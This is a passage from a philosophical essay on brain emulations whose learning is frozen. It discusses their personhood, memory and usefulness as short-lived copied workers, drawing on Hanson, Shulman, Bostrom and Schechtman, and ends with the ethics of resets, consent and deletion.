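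Schechtman later changed her account. In *Staying Alive* (2014), she says that a person is someone who lives a characteristic kind of life among other people, and that others can partly maintain this life for them. Families do this for babies and relatives with dementia. On this account, a fully frozen emulation would have a much better claim to remain a person if it lived with friends who told it the news and reminded it of its plans than if it worked alone.

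### Promises, convictions, grief and friendship

Even with good company, a fully frozen emulation that ran for years would lack a lot. It could sincerely promise at breakfast to telephone a friend at noon, but by noon it would not remember the promise. A colleague might convince it at ten o'clock that one of its political beliefs was wrong, but by half past ten it would hold the old belief as firmly as ever, and the colleague would have to start over.

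If a frozen emulation's brother died, it would grieve when it heard, and then forget. Forgetting would end the pain each time, but the emulation would not recover from the loss, because the news would be just as bad the next time. It also could not come to know anyone new. Someone who visited every day for ten years would gradually learn its jokes and moods, as Suzanne Corkin learned H.M.'s, but the emulation would not recognize the visitor from one day to the next.

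These losses would probably not stop the emulation from being a person. K.C. and D.B. suffered much the same losses, and people who knew them did not conclude that they had stopped being people. Those people thought something terrible had happened to K.C. and D.B., which makes sense only if there was still someone for it to happen to.

A critic might reply that K.C. could still change slowly, while a fully frozen emulation cannot. On this view, a person must be able to develop, and a mind that always returns to the same state is more like a very detailed portrait. This objection has some force, but the emulation might be unable to change only because its builders had set the learning rate to zero. If they found a learning rule they trusted and raised the rate, it would start to learn again. It would be odd to say that a new person had come into existence at that moment, in the middle of a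 conversation and with someone else's memories. It seems more natural to say that the emulation was already a person and had become able to change.

### Could written records replace the missing memories?

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without question. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

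If so, an emulation with good enough records would not be fully frozen, because part of its mind would be in a file that can change. Its builders could make the file more convenient than Otto's notebook, for example by displaying the relevant entry in the corner of the emulation's vision whenever it met someone.

Several philosophers have attacked the argument. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can affect a mind constantly without being part of it, and that marks on paper mean something only because people have given them meaning. Robert Rupert points out that a notebook does not behave like human memory. Learning one list of word pairs can make it harder for a person to learn a second list that pairs the same words differently, but writing down one list does not interfere with writing down another. Daniel Weiskopf argues that real beliefs adjust to one another. If Inga hears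 that the museum has burned down, her plans for the afternoon change at once, along with much else. Otto has to find and correct every entry that mentions the museum.

Whether a diary counts as part of someone's mind matters little for keeping promises, since people with normal memories also rely on diaries and alarms. Records are less helpful with convictions. Otto's notebook fills a gap, because he has no other belief about where the museum is. But a fully frozen emulation that read "I no longer think prisons reduce crime" would still believe that they do. It might trust the note or suspect a trick. If the note also gave the argument, the emulation could be persuaded again, but it would have to go through the argument every time.

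| | Fully frozen, without records | Fully frozen, with good records | Fixed-wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a promise made this morning | No | Yes, if something prompts it to look | Yes |
| Change a firm belief | For a few minutes | Has to be persuaded again each time | Probably, at least for days |
| Recover from a bereavement | No, it only forgets | Hears the news again with each reading | Uncertain, because recovery takes months |
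| Get to know someone new | No | Knows facts about them but does not find them familiar | Probably, over several days |

Records could make grief worse, because the emulation would learn of the brother's death as news each time it read an honest file. The operators could leave the death out, but then the emulation would go on making plans to see him. It might be kinder to record the death where the emulation would look only if it asked about him.

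The file would also give anyone who could edit it power over the emulation. They could invent or delete a promise, and the emulation would have no memory to check the file against. A forged diary can deceive normal people too, but they usually remember enough to notice that something is wrong.

### A run of a few hours

Most of these problems take time to appear. An emulation that ran for only an hour, like a person over the same period, would seldom need to recover from a bereavement or form a lifelong friendship. Nobody thinks that a patient with transient global amnesia stops being a person for the hours it lasts, and a fully frozen emulation would keep the older memories that such a patient temporarily loses.

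It would still let people down in small ways. Ten minutes into a meeting, it might agree to raise a point at the end and then fail to do so. It might accept a correction and later repeat the mistake. A fixed-wiring emulation should easily remember to raise the point and avoid repeating the mistake, and over a single day it might not show any of the losses in the table.

A short run also has limits unrelated to plasticity. An emulation that will stop at five o'clock cannot keep a promise for next Tuesday, however good its memory is, unless someone resumes it or carries out the promise on its behalf. The patient with transient global amnesia will still be around on Tuesday. But promises made before the scan would carry over to every copy. If the original person had promised a friend never to reveal a secret, even a fully frozen emulation would remember that promise at the start of every run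 and could keep it until the run ended.

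## What use would frozen emulations be as copied workers?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most emulated workers would exist for only a few hours. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he asks what the world would be like if brain emulations became cheap before any other kind of AI could do most human jobs. An employer could then train one emulation and copy it a million times. If short runs were the most profitable way to use these copies, it might matter little whether they could form lasting memories.

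### Why employers might want short runs

Hanson calls a short-lived copy a spur. It starts at the beginning of a working day, and by the end of the day its owner has either ended it or retired it to a much slower, cheaper speed. Many spurs would do a single task lasting about an hour. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Every day the plumber splits into 1,000 copies, each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, although the copies together spent over 99% of their time working.

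Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, and a rough calculation gives the same range. An emulation that continues from day to day also uses computing time when it sleeps and relaxes. Each hour of work takes two hours of computing if it works 12 hours a day, and three if it works eight. Spurs avoid nearly all of this extra computing because one night's sleep before the copying refreshes them all.

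In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman proposed that an employer regularly save an emulation's state, find the moment when it worked best and start a copy from that moment for every short task. Deleting the copy afterwards would free the computer for the next one. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom likewise suggests that replacing a tired emulation with a saved, rested one might be cheaper than letting it sleep.

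Shulman and Bostrom also see resets as a way to keep workers loyal. An employer could test one saved state thoroughly and delete each copy before its values could change or it could plot with others. A fully frozen emulation would have some of this loyalty without resets, because it would forget any new grudge within a few minutes.

### A spur can still learn

None of these proposals shows that a frozen emulation would be good enough. A spur is an ordinary emulation that learns normally while it runs, and its owner discards that learning only at the end. Two hours into a job, one of Hanson's plumbers still remembers which pipes it has tested, while a fully frozen plumber would have forgotten within minutes.

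Hanson's solution to one problem with spurs relies heavily on this learning. People get annoyed when a colleague forgets what they said, so Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, which would work together and then end or retire together, so that no member would meet a colleague who had lost their shared memories. Copying whole teams would not help fully frozen emulations, because they would forget one another's remarks within a single meeting.

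How much a worker needs to learn during a run depends on the job. Bostrom suggests that a trained shop assistant or customer service agent may need to remember new information for only 20 minutes. People retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds during transient global amnesia, so even these jobs would probably be too hard for a fully frozen emulation without notes.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives the example of an emulated surgeon who performs five operations a day. When the surgeon gets tired, the hospital lets it finish the current operation and then replaces it with a rested copy. The new copy doesn't need to remember the previous patient, but during an operation it must remember what it has already done.

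The table applies the earlier findings about memory to five jobs. It assumes that the person was good at the job before the scan and that a fixed-wiring emulation has accurate rules for LTP.

| Job for a short-lived copy | What it has to remember from the run | Fully frozen emulation | Fixed-wiring emulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying figures from a form | The figure it has just read | Probably able | Able |
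| Helping a customer for 20 minutes | The complaint and the solutions already tried | Only with a log it keeps rereading | Able |
| Repairing a leak in two hours | Which valves are shut and which pipes it has tested | Only with a strict checklist | Able |
| Performing an operation | What it has cut, closed and left inside the patient | Too dangerous without someone else keeping track | Probably able |
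| Learning new software and using it the same day | How the software works | Very poor | Probably able |

A fixed-wiring emulation could therefore do most of the work that Hanson assigns to spurs. Its main weakness is that it might not keep memories over days or weeks, but this would not matter for a copy that ended the same evening.

### The cost of explaining the job

A fresh copy may know its trade but not today's task. Someone has to tell it who the customer is, what has gone wrong and what earlier copies have tried. If each run starts with a briefing, the share of the run left for useful work is

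productive share = 1 − (length of briefing / length of run)

The next table uses a 30-minute briefing as an example. Its last two columns compare the copy with a worker who continues from day to day and needs no briefing, starting from Hanson's estimate that spurs cost a half or a third as much.

| Length of run | Productive share | Saving if spurs cost half as much | Saving if spurs cost a third as much |
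| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50% | None | 1.5 times cheaper |
| 90 minutes | 67% | 1.3 times cheaper | 2 times cheaper |
| 4 hours | 88% | 1.8 times cheaper | 2.6 times cheaper |
| 8 hours | 94% | 1.9 times cheaper | 2.8 times cheaper |

With one-hour runs, the briefing could use up the whole saving. Longer runs solve this only if the copy remembers the briefing. If it forgets everything after 90 minutes, as the patient WO does, it needs a new briefing every 90 minutes and can spend at most 67% of its time working, even if it runs all day.

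A fully frozen emulation that forgot after three minutes could not take in a 30-minute briefing. It could spend one minute of every three on instructions and also work 67% of the time, but only in jobs that someone can explain in a minute. A fixed-wiring emulation should remember its briefing for the whole day and work the full 94%.

Employers could spend less time on briefings by briefing one emulation and then copying it. Shulman suggests this for longer jobs, with new snapshots taken after the emulation has learned what it needs to know. If one 30-minute briefing served 20 copies that each worked for half an hour, 95% of the total running time would be productive. But the emulation has to be able to learn during the briefing, because a snapshot of a fully frozen one would contain only the last few minutes of what it had heard.

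Builders could combine the two kinds of emulation by letting synaptic strengths change during the briefing, saving the result and then setting the learning rate to zero in the copies. The copies would remember the briefing for as long as they ran, because the saved strengths would not fade. They would still forget their own work, but they would start each task knowing what it was for. This might suit a team whose rules for LTP worked well enough for half an hour of learning but made the emulation unstable after a day.

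Fatigue also affects how long a run should be. According to figures Alexander quotes from Hanson, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. Hanson concludes that workers need about a tenth of the day for breaks and that many spurs would last about an hour.

On those figures, whether to reset a tired copy or give it a break depends on how long the briefing takes. With a five-minute briefing, the best time to reset is after about 100 minutes. The employer then gets about 90% of the output of a worker who never tired and needed no briefing, compared with 87% from an eight-hour run with a six-minute break after every hour of work. With a 30-minute briefing, the best time to reset is after about four hours, and the employer gets only 76%, compared with 83% with breaks. Frequent resets are therefore most useful for simple jobs, which are also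 the ones a fully frozen emulation is most likely to manage.

### Amnesic people at work

Some people with severe amnesia have held jobs. Milner and colleagues report that H.M.'s work at a rehabilitation centre included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display, and that after six months he could not describe his work there. He could do the task without remembering the previous display because the half-finished one in front of him showed what came next.

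In the late 1980s, the psychologists Elizabeth Glisky and Daniel Schacter taught a more demanding task, computer data entry, to a woman who had developed severe amnesia after a brain infection. They used a method called vanishing cues, in which the learner first sees most of an answer and then fewer letters each time until she can produce it without help. With a great deal of repetition, she learned more than 250 separate facts and rules for the job, which she then did accurately and efficiently in a real workplace.

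Both cases show that someone can do useful work without remembering the day's events, provided that each item is short and the rules stay the same. But both people could still learn slowly. The woman Glisky and Schacter trained, for example, could not have learned the rules without lasting changes somewhere in her brain. A fully frozen emulation could not learn this way, so if its employer changed the form it was filling in, practice would not teach it the new one.

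If the living person learned the 250 facts before the scan, every copy would start with them, which could avoid part of this problem. The two patients' cases offer some support for this approach, but neither patient had a job in which a mistake could cause trouble two hours later.

### Where new skills would come from

A workforce of spurs needs some emulations that keep learning. Bostrom imagines a few emulations training for years with coaches and regular assessments. Employers would use the best of them as templates and make millions of copies a day. Even a small improvement in a template would be valuable because every copy would share it.

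In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that a workforce made up only of short-lived copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt differently to different tasks, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Even routine work can teach people something worth keeping. When the economist Bryan Caplan reviewed Hanson's book on Econlib in 2016, a reader asked why anyone would leave an emulated chef running after it had produced a recipe. Hanson replied that in many jobs, workers gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers.

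If only fully frozen emulations existed, they could not be trained, so each new skill would require a new scan of a living person who had it. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of young people who can learn more. But if emulations could not learn after the scan, employers would have little reason to choose young people and would keep scanning experts. The experts' copies would slowly go out of date as tools, laws and prices changed.

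Fixed-wiring emulations could undergo some training themselves. They might learn a new program in a day and serve as templates for copies the next morning. It is less certain that they could become experts in a new profession, because that takes years and evidence from mice suggests that new connections may matter after days or weeks.

The demand for emulated workers is also less certain than when Hanson wrote. He assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In his talk, he says that ordinary software would take two to four centuries to reach human ability at the rate AI researchers reported to him. AI has since advanced much faster than that. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Language models can also read a long briefing in seconds. An employer with short, self-contained computer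 tasks would probably use them instead of a frozen emulation, unless the job needed a particular person's knowledge or judgement.

Caplan's objections are mostly about other parts of the scenario. He finds Hanson's evidence that the economy would double every month "astoundingly weak", and would be amazed if emulations even doubled its annual growth rate. But spurs would save money in a slowly growing economy too, as long as emulations were cheap enough to compete.

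### Is ending a copy like forgetting a party?

In his talk, Hanson asks his audience to imagine taking a drug at the start of a party that will prevent them from remembering it. As the party ends, they could think, "I am about to die, because nobody tomorrow will remember being me." Or they could think that they will still be there tomorrow but won't remember the party. Hanson expects spurs to take the second view of their own end, because a competitive economy would favour emulations that hold it. He doesn't claim that the view is philosophically correct.

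That prediction is plausible, but the spurs' calm would be poor evidence that ending them was harmless, because employers would have chosen them for it. Alexander similarly says that it hardly matters for Hanson's forecast whether deletion is death, since the emulations who think it isn't will be the ones who volunteer.

The comparison with the party also leaves out the fact that the person who wakes up the next day has the same brain that was at the party, whereas the copy that replaces a spur did not live through what the spur did. Shulman mentions a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But that copy remembers everything up to the moment of destruction. Someone could therefore believe that people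 survive the machine and still think that a spur dies, because the spur's replacement doesn't remember what the spur did.

*Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes turning off a copy as "in a sense killing a person". Shulman points out that a copy could agree and still accept being turned off. A soldier may be willing to die for a country, and a copy might find the sacrifice easier if others could take up its projects and commitments.

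Freezing makes Hanson's view more convincing when an emulation is reset. Suppose an operator resets a fully frozen emulation at noon to its nine o'clock state. Even if left running, it would have forgotten the morning within a few minutes, so the reset takes away only its latest thoughts. Resetting an ordinary spur takes away three hours of memories it would otherwise have kept, along with anything it had decided or come to care about.

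This argument works only if the operator restarts the emulation. If the operator switches it off for good, it loses all the experiences it would have had, however little it would have remembered of them. Someone who thinks H.M.'s death at 82 was a loss to him can't argue that forgetting leaves a frozen emulation with nothing to lose.

### Consent from someone who forgets

Hanson answers worries about exploitation by arguing that copies can agree to the terms before they exist. The original knows that some of its copies will work for two hours and end, and every copy remembers accepting this. The agreement is better than none, but the plumber who renews it each day has never been one of the copies that ended, so twenty years of pleasant memories are no evidence of what the other 999 copies felt in their last few minutes.

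Caplan thinks employers would choose the most docile people to copy, and asks why they would not also use pain or threats. Hanson argues in his book that punishment by pain is so rare in modern workplaces that it probably does not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, so its rarity shows little about workers who can't leave. A fully frozen emulation would soon forget a threat. If it was conscious, it would still feel pain for as long as the pain lasted, but it could not complain afterwards because it would not remember it.

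Resets also make it easy to get around a refusal. Suppose an emulation refuses a job 99 times out of 100, and small differences in wording or timing account for the one acceptance. An operator who resets it after every refusal and asks again has a 95% chance of getting a yes within 300 attempts. The copy that says yes will not know about the earlier refusals. With a fully frozen emulation, the operator could simply wait a few minutes and ask again without resetting it. Consent would mean more if someone other than the operator kept a permanent record of every request and treated one copy's refusal as a reason to stop asking the others.

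The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, depicts the abuse of copied workers in the form of an encyclopedia article. Its subject is a brain scan of a man named Miguel Acevedo, made in 2031, which people have copied and put to work all over the world. Courts have ruled that Acevedo has no right to control how others use the scan, and he comes to wish that every copy could be deleted. The scan wakes up enthusiastic about the new technology, so the article recommends telling it that the year is 2033, when the research would still seem exciting. The copies can learn while they run, but resets keep them ignorant. A fully frozen emulation would be even easier to deceive, because it would soon forget the truth if it discovered it.

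A saved state also fixes the mood every run starts in. If the person was frightened or had a headache when the state was saved, a million one-hour runs could contain a million hours of it, or about 114 years. A cheerful, comfortable state would be repeated just as often. Bostrom warns that employers would choose whichever mood was most productive, and nobody knows whether that would be joyful eagerness or fear of making mistakes.

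Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds might have stronger moral claims than humans, because there could be far more of them and each might benefit more from the same resources. Even if a frozen emulation's interest in one extra hour were small, an employer who ran millions of copies would have to consider millions of such interests.

They have also argued that informed consent is not always enough to protect digital workers, particularly if someone has engineered the consent or if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge underclass. They also propose storing advanced AI systems instead of destroying them, so that people could later revive them and give them better lives. For fully frozen emulations, this would take fairly little storage. All the copies of one person would share the same synaptic strengths, so the archive would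 need only one complete brain, plus the final state of each run's neural activity and short-term plasticity. A revived copy could finish the thought it was having when its run ended, but it would not remember the hours it had worked.
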